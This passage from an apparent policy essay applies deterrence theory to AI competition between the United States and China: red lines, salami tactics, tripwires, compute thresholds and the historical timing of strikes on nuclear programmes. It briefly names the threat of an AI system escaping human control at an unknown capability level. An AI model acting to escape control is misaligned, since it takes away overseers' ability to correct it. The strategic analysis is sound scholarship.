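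That calculation overstates the case for sabotage, because the formula assumes that force settles the matter permanently, while sabotage may only delay the rival. In the example, each year of delay is worth about a third of one year's benefits to the declining state, whichever side would do better in the later bargaining. Sabotage is worthwhile only if the state's losses from it, including any retaliation, are smaller than that gain. The state may also have to do it again the next year, against a rival that is now on guard.

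If sabotage only postpones a one-year rise in power, the same reason for war returns later. But if it stretches the rise over four years, the left side of the condition drops from 0.36 to 0.23, and war is no longer worthwhile on the generous terms. Slowing the rise in this way could therefore prevent a war, as long as the sabotage itself did not provoke one.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists earlier campaigns against nuclear programmes, including American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran and American cyber sabotage in North Korea, which nevertheless has nuclear weapons.

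Sabotage that costs little and does little damage could also encourage each side to strike first. Powell shows that a first-strike advantage works like a sudden shift in power, because a state that holds back gives its rival the chance to use it. For patient states, the threshold is the same as before. When war destroys a fifth of the value, no peaceful settlement is stable if striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. When the conflict destroys only 2 percent, the threshold is about 2 points. This strengthens Mazarr's objection that MAIM requires states to be always ready to strike, because a smaller advantage would tempt a state to go first when attacks cost less and do less damage.

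## Red lines drawn across continuous quantities

MAIM can deter a state only if that state knows which of its actions would provoke an attack and believes the attack would come. A rival draws a red line to convey both.

### What makes a red line credible

A state that threatens to act if a rival crosses a red line must be able to say where the line is and see when the rival has crossed it. Crossing the line must also look clearly different from stopping just short of it. Once the rival has crossed, the threatening state must prefer acting to letting it pass, because a rival that expects a bluff has no reason to stop. The rival also needs some assurance that it will be safe if it stays on the permitted side, since otherwise it gains nothing by holding back.

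An army crossing a border river meets these conditions fairly well. But when the line is set at an amount of uranium or a score on AI tests, going slightly over it does barely more harm than stopping slightly below it, so a forceful response looks disproportionate.

Suppose a rival's AI programme will advance in 100 small steps, each of which does a government 1 unit of harm. The government could end the programme at any point, but the rival's retaliation would do it 20 units of harm. The government has declared that it will not tolerate more than 50 steps, and the rival takes the 51st. That step does far less harm than the retaliation would, and the government has already tolerated 50 like it.

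The government might still act to prevent the remaining 49 steps, which would be worth 49 units, but it could also wait to see whether the rival stops after one more. Waiting allows 1 more unit of harm and saves 20 units if the rival then stops, so it is worthwhile whenever the chance of that is above 5 percent. The same reasoning applies after the 52nd step and the 53rd, and a government that follows it may never act. If the next step would instead do 30 units of harm, waiting would not be worthwhile even if the rival were certain to stop afterwards.

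Fast progress can ease the problem that smooth progress creates. Suppose the government reviews its decision once a month, and the rival used to take one step a month but now takes ten. The government then loses 10 units by waiting another month, so waiting makes sense only if the rival is more than 50 percent likely to stop. A line on a smooth scale is therefore easier to enforce when progress is fast, as long as the government notices in time and can still stop the programme.

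A government may also enforce a line to protect its reputation. In the original example, if backing down also meant losing 19 units of credibility, waiting would no longer be worthwhile. The government loses that credibility only if other countries agree that the rival crossed the line, which is an argument for stating the line exactly. But Altman and Powers (2022) point out in *When Redlines Fail* that an adversary can ignore a stated red line, and the government then has to choose between an expensive response and a public retreat.

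### Gaps that challengers look for

In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, the political scientist Daniel Altman (2015) treats a crisis between states as a contest in which one side looks for gains it can take without crossing a red line, while the other tries to draw lines that leave no such gains. A line can fail because it is imprecise, or because it is arbitrary, with nothing to distinguish it from nearby alternatives. It can also be incomplete, leaving open another route to the same goal, or unverifiable, so that the defender cannot tell whether anyone has crossed it.

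A precise limit can still be arbitrary. If the limit is 240 kilograms, for example, few people could explain why 239 is acceptable and 241 is a reason for war.

Altman found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a gray area, such as an island between two countries or an ambiguous stretch of border. This suggests that challengers look for weak lines, but judging how much the weakness matters would also require knowing how many gray areas nobody tried to seize.

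A gap in a red line is useful only against a defender who is reluctant to fight. A review of Altman's later work in South Asian Voices, an online magazine on the region's security, gives the example of Kargil in 1999, when Pakistani troops occupied positions on the Indian side of the Line of Control without openly using force. India attacked them as soon as it discovered them but kept the fighting on its own side of the Line of Control. Many scholars credit Pakistan's nuclear weapons for this restraint, according to the review. The United States and China have at least as much reason to avoid a large war, so gaps in a red line between them would probably be worth exploiting.

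### Experiments with uncertain thresholds

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, the economists Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how uncertainty about a climate catastrophe affects cooperation within groups. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did not affect cooperation, but cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the threshold for catastrophe was.

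Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then varied the amount of uncertainty. They put 500 students in Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1. Every chip paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips to reach a threshold, each member lost €15. Before buying chips, players announced a target for the group and a pledge of their own, neither of them binding.

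The expected threshold was always 150 chips. In one version it was exactly 150, and in the others a computer picked it at random from a range after everyone had chosen.

The theory predicts that behaviour will change suddenly once the range of possible thresholds passes a certain width. Suppose the players are together buying just enough chips to be completely safe, and one of them considers keeping back a single expensive chip. That saves €0.95, net of the €0.05 the chip would have paid back. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range 10 chips wide, the missing chip adds a one-in-ten chance of losing €15, or €1.50 on average, so the player should buy it. With a range of 20, the average loss is €0.75, and the player does better to keep the money. The better choice changes at a range of about 15.8 chips.

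| Threshold | Average loss from keeping back one chip | Groups that made themselves completely safe | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 150 | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145 to 155 version had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. Across the three wider ranges, only one of the 30 groups had any chance, and it was 7 percent.

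Real governments would learn more over time, so Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) included learning in a ten-round game with 240 people in groups of six, reported in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. When players knew that the threshold was $120, 90 percent of groups reached that amount, compared with 30 percent when players knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Some groups learned halfway through that the range had narrowed to between $108 and $132, and 70 percent of these reached $120. With only ten groups per version, that improvement could be due to chance, although the groups with the narrower range contributed significantly more money. Narrowing the range to between $84 and $156 made little difference.

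Governments would have even less information, because nobody can tell them the odds that an AI danger lies at any particular level. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that studies disagree on whether knowing such odds helps groups do better.

These games are limited evidence about deterrence, because the computer deducts the money automatically and loses nothing by doing so, whereas a government has to decide whether to carry out its threat. The players also share the same loss, and they fail because each hopes that the others will pay. The closest parallel in AI is the danger that a system escapes human control at some unknown level of capability. The United States and China would both suffer, but each might be tempted to go a little further while the other held back. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when nature's threshold is too uncertain to deter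 countries, the countries need to enforce restraint themselves. They give the example of trade restrictions under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Their conclusion, if anything, supports threats like MAIM's.

What does carry over to deterrence is the arithmetic. Spreading one large loss over many possible places makes each single step look harmless.

### Iran's uranium

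On 27 September 2012, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu held up a cartoon of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line across its neck. PBS NewsHour's *Netanyahu Raises With 'Red Line'; Obama Still Keeping Cards Close* (2012) described the line as the point beyond which Iranian uranium enrichment would trigger a military response. Power plants generally use uranium enriched to below 5 percent, and bombs need about 90 percent. Iran was enriching some uranium to 20 percent, which takes most of the work needed to reach 90. Netanyahu wanted to stop Iran before it had enough 20 percent uranium for a first bomb.

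"Red lines don't lead to war; red lines prevent war," he said, as quoted by TheBlaze. His examples were NATO's promise to treat an attack on one member as an attack on all, and Kennedy's stand over Cuba. Those lines separated different kinds of action, while his marked an amount. The drawing did not make his line clearer, since many people thought it meant 90 percent of the way to a bomb, according to a commentary from The Washington Institute, an American think tank.

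Iran responded by converting part of its 20 percent uranium into solid reactor fuel. The Forward's *Obama Won't Trip Over Netanyahu's Iran 'Red Line'*, a Reuters report from March 2013, put the amount needed for a bomb at 240 to 250 kilograms in gas form. After the conversion, Iran had 167 kilograms. Israeli officials privately admitted that the deadline had slipped, perhaps indefinitely.

One of them worried that Iran could stop at 230 or 240 kilograms and then produce the last few kilograms between inspectors' weekly visits. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American official, doubted that Israel would attack over so little: "Nobody's going to make a war-or-peace decision based on a few kilograms". Gary Samore, who had advised Obama on proliferation, preferred to call the line a "red zone". Iran had never made a bomb, so even the Iranians did not know exactly how much material they would need.

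The line did influence Iran, which kept its stock below the limit. But Iran went on improving its centrifuges and accumulating uranium of lower purity, and Fitzpatrick criticised Netanyahu for drawing attention away from both. In Altman's terms, the line was incomplete. Another analysis from The Washington Institute recommended several red lines that would together close off every route to a weapon. These would be harder for Iran to evade, but would also give Israel more small violations to judge.

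Israel had already drawn several red lines in succession. JTA's *Israel’s ever-shifting red lines, and what’s missing from the Iran debate* summarises the finding of Graham Allison, a former Pentagon official, that each time Iran crossed a line, Israel retreated to the next. The United States later had similar trouble. In 2019 the Trump administration declared that Iran must not reduce the time it would need to produce enough material for a bomb below one year. *The new red line on Iran will fail*, by Brewer and Nephew, gave that line little chance of holding. *A Redline for Iran?*, by Brewer and Miller, recounts that in 2021 the American envoy warned Iran not to get "too close for comfort". By 2022 Iran had more uranium enriched to 20 percent than Netanyahu's limit allowed, but Israel did not bomb Iran's enrichment plants until 2025.

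A nuclear test would have been a much clearer line. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, calls it a "shiny bright signal" that foreign observers can recognise from a distance. Before a test, they have to guess how far a programme has got. Drawing the line there also avoids treating a country as guilty merely for having the means to build a bomb. But Israel is thought to have built its arsenal without an acknowledged test, and India called its 1974 test peaceful and got a mild response. The larger drawback for preventive action is that a country that has tested a bomb may already have another. Lebovic thinks these arguments over where to draw the line are really about Iran's intentions, which measuring uranium cannot establish.

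### Syria's chemical weapons

In August 2012 Obama told reporters that Syria's government would cross a red line for the United States if it started moving or using "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons. A line between poison gas and other weapons marks a difference in kind, much like the limits Schelling thought most likely to hold. But "a whole bunch" is a quantity, so it was unclear whether a small attack would count.

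American intelligence agencies concluded in the spring of 2013 that Syrian forces had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale. In June the White House estimated that such attacks had killed 100 to 150 people, and promised more support for the rebels. On 21 August, a sarin attack in Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than 1,400 people by the American count, though other estimates were much lower. President Obama prepared a military strike but decided to ask Congress first, where he seemed likely to lose. Before Congress voted, Russia and the United States agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons.

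Syria handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, so the threat achieved something even though Obama did not carry it out. But government forces went on to drop chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical outside the declared stockpile, and used sarin again in 2017. President Trump responded to the sarin attack with 59 cruise missiles.

After Ghouta, the United States had strong evidence that chemical weapons, a recognisable category, had killed a great many people, and it still did not attack. If a government does not want to fight, a clearer line may only make its reluctance more obvious. So it would be a mistake to blame all inaction over AI on the lack of a clear threshold.

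### The dispute over MAIM's red line

MAIM's critics say it has no clear line at all. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, compare it with nuclear deterrence, where a state knows to retaliate when enemy missiles are on their way. AI development has no event as clear as this. If the United States moves gradually towards superintelligence, they ask, at what level should China decide it has gone too far? They call this a "salami slicing problem". They also note that most people see training an AI model as normal and bombing a data centre as an outrage, so China would have to overturn that view before its threat seemed reasonable.

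In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that MAIM does have a line, which a state crosses when a huge number of its AI systems design the next generation without human help. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws that require "reasonable" behaviour also work without defining it exactly. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some lines are too vague, such as "AGI".

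An ambiguous red line can deter a rival better than an exact one. Suppose a rival gains 1 unit from each further step and knows that an attack is equally likely to come at any of the next 20 steps. If it would lose 50 units in an attack, the first step carries an average loss of 2.5 for a gain of 1, so the rival does better to stay out of the whole zone. With an exact line, it could safely go right up to the line, as Iran did.

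But if the rival would lose only 10 from an attack, the average loss is 0.5 and the rival goes ahead. It also goes ahead under the larger penalty if it thinks the chance of any attack is below 40 percent. This matters because sabotage may be a fairly light penalty. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr that a state loses about as much by stopping its programme voluntarily as by having it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still push a rival towards less dangerous methods and make it spend money on protection. Those benefits are smaller than preventing the bid for dominance.

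The examples from cyberwar and law are weaker than they look. States may have left the American grid alone because they had no good reason to attack it in peacetime. A blackout would also be obvious and harmful immediately, while automated AI research might do no visible harm for months. Courts can settle disputes about what is reasonable, but the United States and China have no court that both would obey on such a matter.

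### Automation by degrees

Automated AI research does not make a good red line because laboratories can adopt it gradually. Hendrycks and colleagues define intelligence recursion as "fully autonomous" research, distinct from today's AI-assisted research. Between the two, AI systems might write the code while people choose the experiments, then propose experiments for people to approve, until one person approves a long list each week. A laboratory could avoid crossing the line for years by keeping that person.

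If AI does a share *f* of the research work in practically no time, and people do the rest at their old speed, research runs 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Automating half the work doubles the speed, automating 90 percent multiplies it by ten, and automating 99 percent multiplies it by a hundred. The tenfold speed-up that worries Hendrycks and colleagues would therefore arrive while people still did a tenth of the work, so a red line at full autonomy would be too late.

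The same formula also gives some support to their choice. Going from 50 to 51 percent automation adds about 2 percent to the speed, while going from 98 to 99 percent doubles it. The last steps could therefore do far more harm than the earlier ones, as a credible line requires. In practice, chip shortages and the time experiments take would limit the speed-up and make the change less abrupt.

A rival would still have to find out how much of the work people were doing. From outside, a data centre running automated AI research could look much like one answering customers' questions. Hendrycks and Khoja think the move from automated research to superintelligence would take months to years, leaving time for spies or inspectors to discover it. If it took only days or weeks, as the critic David Abecassis fears, they would use inspections to enforce earlier lines with a larger margin of safety.

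Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that states start with minor sabotage and escalate gradually if the rival continues. This is probably their best answer to the problem of proportion, because a threat to answer a small step with a small response is easier to believe. They add that early sabotage can itself show the rival that it has crossed a line. However, they recommend some kinds of cyberattack partly because the victim could mistake them for ordinary technical trouble, and a laboratory that blames a failed training run on a bug will not realise that it has been warned.

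### Thresholds measured in computing power

Lawmakers have already drawn lines across one continuous quantity in AI: training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets the line at 10²⁶, as did a 2023 order by President Biden that Trump later revoked.

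The European threshold is a tenth of the Californian one, and nothing special happens to a model at either. But both are round numbers that are easy to state, and a developer can calculate fairly well whether a model has passed them.

A foreign government would find that harder. Suppose it knows that a site has 100,000 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the developer uses 40 percent of that capacity for a single training run, the run reaches 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. The government would know that the developer could cross the line within a month, but not whether it did so or used the chips to serve customers.

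A fixed compute threshold also corresponds to different levels of ability over time. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, developers could build an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute after a little over three years, and a model that once required compute well above the threshold could be trained below it. The AI Act allows for some of this. The European Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it as posing a systemic risk, and a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is an exception.

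These thresholds can be arbitrary because crossing them has modest consequences. A developer may have to test its model, publish information about it and report serious incidents. The line has to go somewhere, so asking for a safety report at 1.01 × 10²⁶ operations but not at 0.99 × 10²⁶ is defensible. Threatening to bomb a data centre over the same difference would be much less convincing. A compute threshold could still be useful between rivals if crossing it led only to an inspection or a demand for talks.

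### A crossing that Anthropic declared

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has a safety policy that sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic first told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, then filed an amendment on 10 November 2026 saying that it had. Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

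The previous day, Anthropic had published an assessment of its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, concluding with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

METR, an outside evaluator with access to private data, found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed their early warning threshold in mid-July (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). But METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative, for fear of helping competitors.

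Chinese analysts would presumably have less information than METR did. Anthropic's announcement gave them a definite date, but that date marked a judgement about the future. The judgement also concerned only a doubling of speed. In the simple formula above, that corresponds to automating half the work, far short of the full autonomy in MAIM's red line. China would have trouble convincing anyone that this justified an attack. If governments started treating such announcements as grounds for sabotage, AI companies would have a strong reason to stop making them.

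## Salami tactics and the fait accompli

A rival can exploit a weak red line by dividing a large gain into pieces that are each too small to fight over. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling credits the method to children. A child told not to go in the water sits on the bank and puts both feet in. If nobody objects, the child stands up, wades about at the same depth, and then goes a little deeper. Before long the parent is only asking the child to stay in sight. Wildeford and Delaney see this "salami slicing problem" in MAIM.

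### How small steps wear down a commitment

No government enforces a commitment in every detail. If a few drunken soldiers wander across a border, the other side will not start a war. Schelling concludes that every commitment has some threshold below which it does not apply, and that usually nobody knows exactly where that threshold is.

The challenger starts with a step that is probably below the threshold, often with an excuse ready, such as that a driver got lost or an officer misunderstood his orders. If the defender resists, the challenger can apologise and withdraw without losing face. If the defender lets it pass, the challenger repeats the step or enlarges it until it becomes normal. The next step starts from that status quo, and the defender then has to explain why it objects now when it accepted something almost as bad earlier.

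Each step also shifts the need to make the first move from the challenger to the defender, which must now act if it wants to undo the change. Jackson (2016), in *Grappling with the Fait Accompli*, quotes the political scientist Oran Young's description of a fait accompli as "the initiative that forces the opponent to initiate". A defender can try to prevent a step by issuing a threat and waiting indefinitely, but to reverse one it needs a deadline and may have to start the punishment before the challenger believes the threat. Schelling called this harder task "compellence".

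Salami tactics do not always work. In Schelling's view, the Soviet Union used them in Cuba for a long time without realising that American patience had a limit.

### How states take territory

*Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (Altman 2018) distinguishes brute force, coercion and the fait accompli using the example of a thief who wants a man's wallet. The thief can shoot the man and take it (brute force), threaten him until he hands it over (coercion), or grab it and bet that he will not fight to get it back (the fait accompli).

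The fait accompli, or land grab, is by far the most common way of gaining territory by pressure or force. Altman's *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017) counts 112 land grabs that seized territory between 1918 and 2016, but only 13 public threats that led a state to give up territory. Altman classifies attempts to conquer an entire state, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, as brute force, and attempts to take a small part of one, such as Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, as land grabs. Czechoslovakia's surrender of the Sudetenland in 1938 is an example of coercion.

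This classification relies largely on how much an attacker tried to take as evidence of its intentions. The totals also don't show which method is more likely to succeed, since states may make fewer threats, and a threat made in private would not count. Still, it is hard to attribute a ratio of almost nine to one to these limitations alone. Islands seem to be particularly tempting targets. Altman found 36 seizures of islands since 1918, of which only one, in the Falklands, led to war. No third country fired a shot to defend any of the victims.

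Altman's 2026 book *Taking Territory* extends the data to 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024. According to a summary by Dartmouth's Dickey Center, *Dan Altman: Taking Territory* (2026), large conquests have become rarer since 1945 while small seizures have continued. States used to start a war and then occupy land, but now they more often seize a small area and then try to avoid war. Miscalculated faits accomplis have still started many of the wars since 1945. The motives often involve a country's image, domestic politics or the ambitions of military officers, so a series of small steps need not follow a master plan.

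### Florida, slice by slice

In *Salami Tactics*, Maass (2021) defines the method by four features: a lasting rivalry, faits accomplis, steps limited enough to avoid major retaliation, and the prospect of repeating them. Maass then models one state deciding whether to take a step and its rival deciding whether to retaliate. In the model, five conditions make the method attractive: the rival would lose a lot by retaliating, the step would be hard to reverse, the state would lose little by taking it, the rival is not too afraid of what comes next, and the state expects to gain more later.

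All five were present when the United States took Florida from Spain. Spain's American empire was collapsing, and Spain could have lost far more than Florida in a war. In 1810 President Madison sent one agent to encourage a revolt in West Florida. Rebels captured the fort at Baton Rouge, and Madison annexed the area a month later. In 1812 another American agent seized Amelia Island with 70 Georgians and nine Floridians. Madison disavowed him but told Georgia's governor not to force the rebels to give the land back. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson took every remaining Spanish fort except one. President Monroe's rebuke convinced the Spanish negotiator that Jackson had acted on his own, but Secretary of State John Quincy Adams then used the captures to press Spain for a deal.

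Spain gave up Florida in 1819 and got a firm border further west in return. Six years later John Quincy Adams, by then president, told his envoy in Mexico to ask about moving that border.

Maass chose this case because it fitted the model, so it illustrates the five conditions but doesn't test them. The model also allows for a state that expects punishment but acts anyway because it expects to keep what it takes. Russia, for example, annexed Crimea although it was almost certain to face sanctions.

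### China's artificial islands

China began large-scale land reclamation in the Spratly Islands, a disputed group in the South China Sea, in September 2013. It piled sand onto reefs, some of which had been under water. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Land Reclamation in the South China Sea* (2015) reports that in June 2015 China's foreign ministry said the work would end within days and that China would then build facilities. In September 2015, CNAS's *American Strategy in the South China Sea* (2015) reported that satellite images showed dredging still under way at two reefs and what might be three new airstrips. Chinese leaders had said the construction was mainly for civilian purposes.

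China now has 9,000-foot runways on three of the Spratly reefs, and its large outposts also have missile facilities. No single load of sand was worth a war, and China had already built the islands by the time their military purpose was obvious. In January 2017 Rex Tillerson, soon to be US secretary of state, said China would have to stop building and would lose access to the islands. The United States did not try to keep China off them, which would have meant using force against islands that were already finished.

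China resumed large-scale building in October 2025, at Antelope Reef in the Paracel Islands further north. The reef had gained about 1,490 acres of new land, nearly as much as China's largest Spratly outpost, according to *Antelope Reef Could Now Be the Largest Island* (2026) by AMTI, a CSIS project that monitors the region. Even so, AMTI expected a base there to bring "incremental, rather than monumental" gains. By August 2026, grading for a probable runway was about half finished, according to TWZ's *China's Massive New Artificial Island in the South China Sea* (2026).

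### Why a state may give way again and again

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) showed why even a perfectly informed and rational state may not stop a series of small losses early, though it can see where they are heading. In the basic model, two states divide a territory. Each year the first state can take more, and the second either accepts this or starts a war that will eliminate one of them. Territory provides military strength, so every concession worsens the second state's odds in any later war. If it fights at once, the odds still reflect the old division, because the first state has had no time to exploit its gain.

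Suppose each state starts with half the territory and has a chance of winning a war equal to its share. The whole territory yields an income of 1 per year, and a war costs the defender 4. With δ at 0.95, as in the earlier examples, owning the whole territory forever is worth 20, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × 20 − 4 = 6 to the defender.

If the defender instead lets the first state take 1 percent of the territory, it receives 0.49 this year. Next year it could fight, with an expected payoff of 0.49 × 20 − 4 = 5.8, which is worth 5.51 today. The total is again 6, so the defender has no reason to fight. If the first state had taken 2 percent, accepting would have been worth only 5.8, and the defender would have gone to war.

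In general, the largest slice the defender will accept is *c*(1 − δ)², where *c* is its cost of war. The same calculation applies every year, so in this example the defender loses 1 percent of the territory annually and disappears after 50 years without a fight. If territory had no effect on military strength, the first state could take 20 percent immediately but would then stop. Fear of future weakness makes the defender accept only much smaller slices, but it still accepts one every year.

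The series can also end peacefully. If an extra 1 percent of territory raised the chance of winning by only 0.2 percentage points, the first state would stop at 75 percent. By then the defender would have lost far more territory than strength, so it would fight to keep the rest.

War can break out when a state cannot make the next slice small enough. A state that gets across a river, or captures high ground such as the Golan Heights, may gain a great deal of strength from very little land, and it cannot credibly promise not to exploit that strength. War can also break out if the two sides cannot divide what they are fighting over. In either case, Fearon finds that war follows only if one state would rather fight than live with the existing division, and that otherwise nothing changes hands.

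So gradual change keeps the peace in this model, whereas a smooth but fast rise in power led to war in the model of preventive war. Powell traces both kinds of conflict to the same commitment problem. But a state that takes territory can keep each slice just small enough for its rival to accept, while nothing keeps growth in power from technology below that limit. With the numbers above and the territory still split equally, the defender would fight if its rival's chance of winning rose by more than about 1 percentage point a year. It would not accept a rise of 4 points even if the rival handed over all of one year's income to buy peace.

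### Does AI progress work the same way?

AI progress has the features that make salami tactics hard to counter. A new model is usually only somewhat better than the last, so a war over any single release would seem absurd, but the improvements add up. The United States and China are also long-term rivals that expect many more rounds of competition.

But a fait accompli usually takes something away. When an American company trains a better model, China keeps all its territory, chips and models. Its relative position may get worse, but it has lost no reef or province that it can demand back. It could only demand that the Americans stop or dismantle what they have built, and either would require compellence.

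Someone who uses salami tactics also keeps the steps small on purpose. AI companies mostly release what they can build and sell, usually within the law, and need not consider how much Beijing will tolerate. This makes a response to any one release harder to justify, and it means nobody is making sure the steps stay below China's threshold, so one could exceed it by accident. The states that started wars by miscalculating land grabs did so even though they were trying to avoid war.

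A red line could create an intention to evade that is now missing. If the line were set at full automation, a laboratory that kept one person approving experiments only to avoid crossing it would be using a salami tactic in the ordinary sense.

Even without such an intention, Maass's five conditions fit AI rather well. Attacking a nuclear power's data centres could be extremely dangerous. Destroying them would not erase what the researchers had learned. Customers and investors pay for much of the progress, so each step costs the government little. Companies can truthfully say they are building products, which may calm a rival's fears. They also expect the next model to be better. A country could therefore end up with the gains of a successful salami campaign without having planned one.

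The most important difference is that the rival can take the same steps. Vietnam has answered China's island building largely by building islands of its own. AMTI's *Keeping Score* (2026) put Vietnam's total at about 2,771 acres of artificial land to China's 5,460. It also said that Vietnam's expansion would probably affect operations in the area more than Antelope Reef would, unless China did something new there. China can likewise respond to American models by training better ones, which is lawful and much safer than sabotage.

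Matching a rival's steps works only while catching up remains possible. Vietnam can still dredge after China builds an island, but American export controls make it harder for China to train models, and automated research could help the leader pull further ahead. Similarly, in Fearon's model, the two sides settle into a balance when extra resources add little to a state's strength, but the stronger side gradually absorbs the weaker when they add a lot. If AI is more like the second case, matching the rival's steps will no longer be enough, and preventive action will look more attractive.

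### Tripwires

The standard remedy for salami tactics is a tripwire, a small force placed where a rival cannot advance without attacking it. During the Cold War, West Berlin had about 12,000 Allied troops, 7,000 of them American, who could not have held the city against the Soviet army. Schelling wrote of them, "Bluntly, they can die." Their deaths would have made it almost impossible for the United States to stay out of the war, so the Soviet Union could not take the city in small steps that each looked harmless.

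But a tripwire deters only attacks on the ground it covers. When the Berlin Wall went up, the Western powers chose to interpret their commitments as not requiring them to knock it down.

Strategists disagree about how well tripwires work. Altman thinks they are often the best way to deter a fait accompli, although sending the troops can itself be a provocation. Reiter and Poast (2021) argue in *The Truth About Tripwires* that small forces deter poorly and that troops sent to deter an attack should be strong enough to change the local balance of power. Slack argues in a doctoral dissertation that, under certain conditions, small forces can deter a conventional war by making it harder for the state that sent them to back down. West Berlin cannot settle the dispute, because the Soviet Union also had to fear nuclear war there.

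A state trailing in AI has nowhere to station tripwire troops, since a rival can train a better model without encountering them. The trailing state could hide malicious code in the rival's data centres and set it to activate at some level of progress. But planting the code would already be an intrusion, and a false reading could start the conflict the code was meant to prevent. Schelling suggested that a state without reliable tripwires might use an occasional booby trap placed at random. Sabotaging a few AI projects unpredictably would be similar, except that an intruder sets off a booby trap, while the trailing state would have to decide to start the sabotage.

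A tripwire might do more to protect a data centre from attack. Schelling mentions a half-serious proposal to put American missiles in the middle of cities, so that no enemy could strike them without provoking massive retaliation. MAIM's supporters want data centres far from cities, which would save lives in an attack but also make attacking easier.

The nearest equivalent for restraining AI would be foreign inspectors stationed at the largest data centres. If a government expelled them, its rival would have a clear event to respond to, even if the two sides had never agreed how much AI progress was too much. But both governments would first have to accept the inspectors, and a host could still reduce their access in small steps, by delaying one visit, closing one room to protect trade secrets, or claiming that a new site was not covered.

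## How attacks on nuclear programmes were timed

Governments that fear a rival's nuclear programme have had to work out whether the danger is real and how long they have left to respond. An alarm is an event that shows the danger is real, such as the discovery of a secret reactor. A deadline is a point after which an attack becomes harder or has worse consequences, such as the day the reactor starts running. A state can have one without the other. If a country expelled foreign inspectors from its data centres, for example, its rival would have an alarm but would not know how long it had left to respond.

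Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Several of these attacks happened during wars, such as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in Norway and Iraq's bombing of Iran's unfinished Bushehr reactor in the 1980s. A state already at war has less to lose by attacking, so decisions made outside a major war are better evidence of how states choose when to attack.

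### Reactors bombed before they ran

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, near Baghdad, on 7 June 1981. France had sold Iraq the reactor openly in the 1970s, so Israel had years of warning. Israel pressed France to cancel the sale, and in 1979 saboteurs, probably Israeli, blew up parts of the reactor in a French warehouse. Some senior Israeli officials, including the head of the Mossad intelligence service, still thought the danger was too distant to justify bombing.

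Israel timed the attack to come before Iraq started the reactor, which Israel expected to happen within months. Prime Minister Menachem Begin argued that bombing a running reactor could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. He also faced an election on 30 June and feared that his opponent would not attack. Iraq was still years from a bomb, since it would have had to run the reactor and then extract plutonium from the used fuel.

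Syria's reactor was discovered much more suddenly. In early 2007 Israel obtained photographs of a nearly finished reactor, of a North Korean type, inside a building in the Syrian desert. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. American analysts were confident that it was a reactor but had little confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. Bush proposed diplomacy instead. Israel bombed the building on 6 September, when the reactor was close to running.

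Very few people had seen the photographs. Israel was acting alone, so secret evidence and a technical deadline were enough for it to attack, and it did not need the public to see the photographs. It kept quiet about the attack until 2018, partly so that Syria's president could avoid retaliating without losing face.

### Clear warnings without an attack

In the early 1960s American officials considered bombing or sabotaging China's nuclear programme, perhaps together with the Soviet Union. In July 1963 President Kennedy's envoy sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who was not interested. In April 1964 a State Department study argued that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack, which might delay the programme by only a few years.

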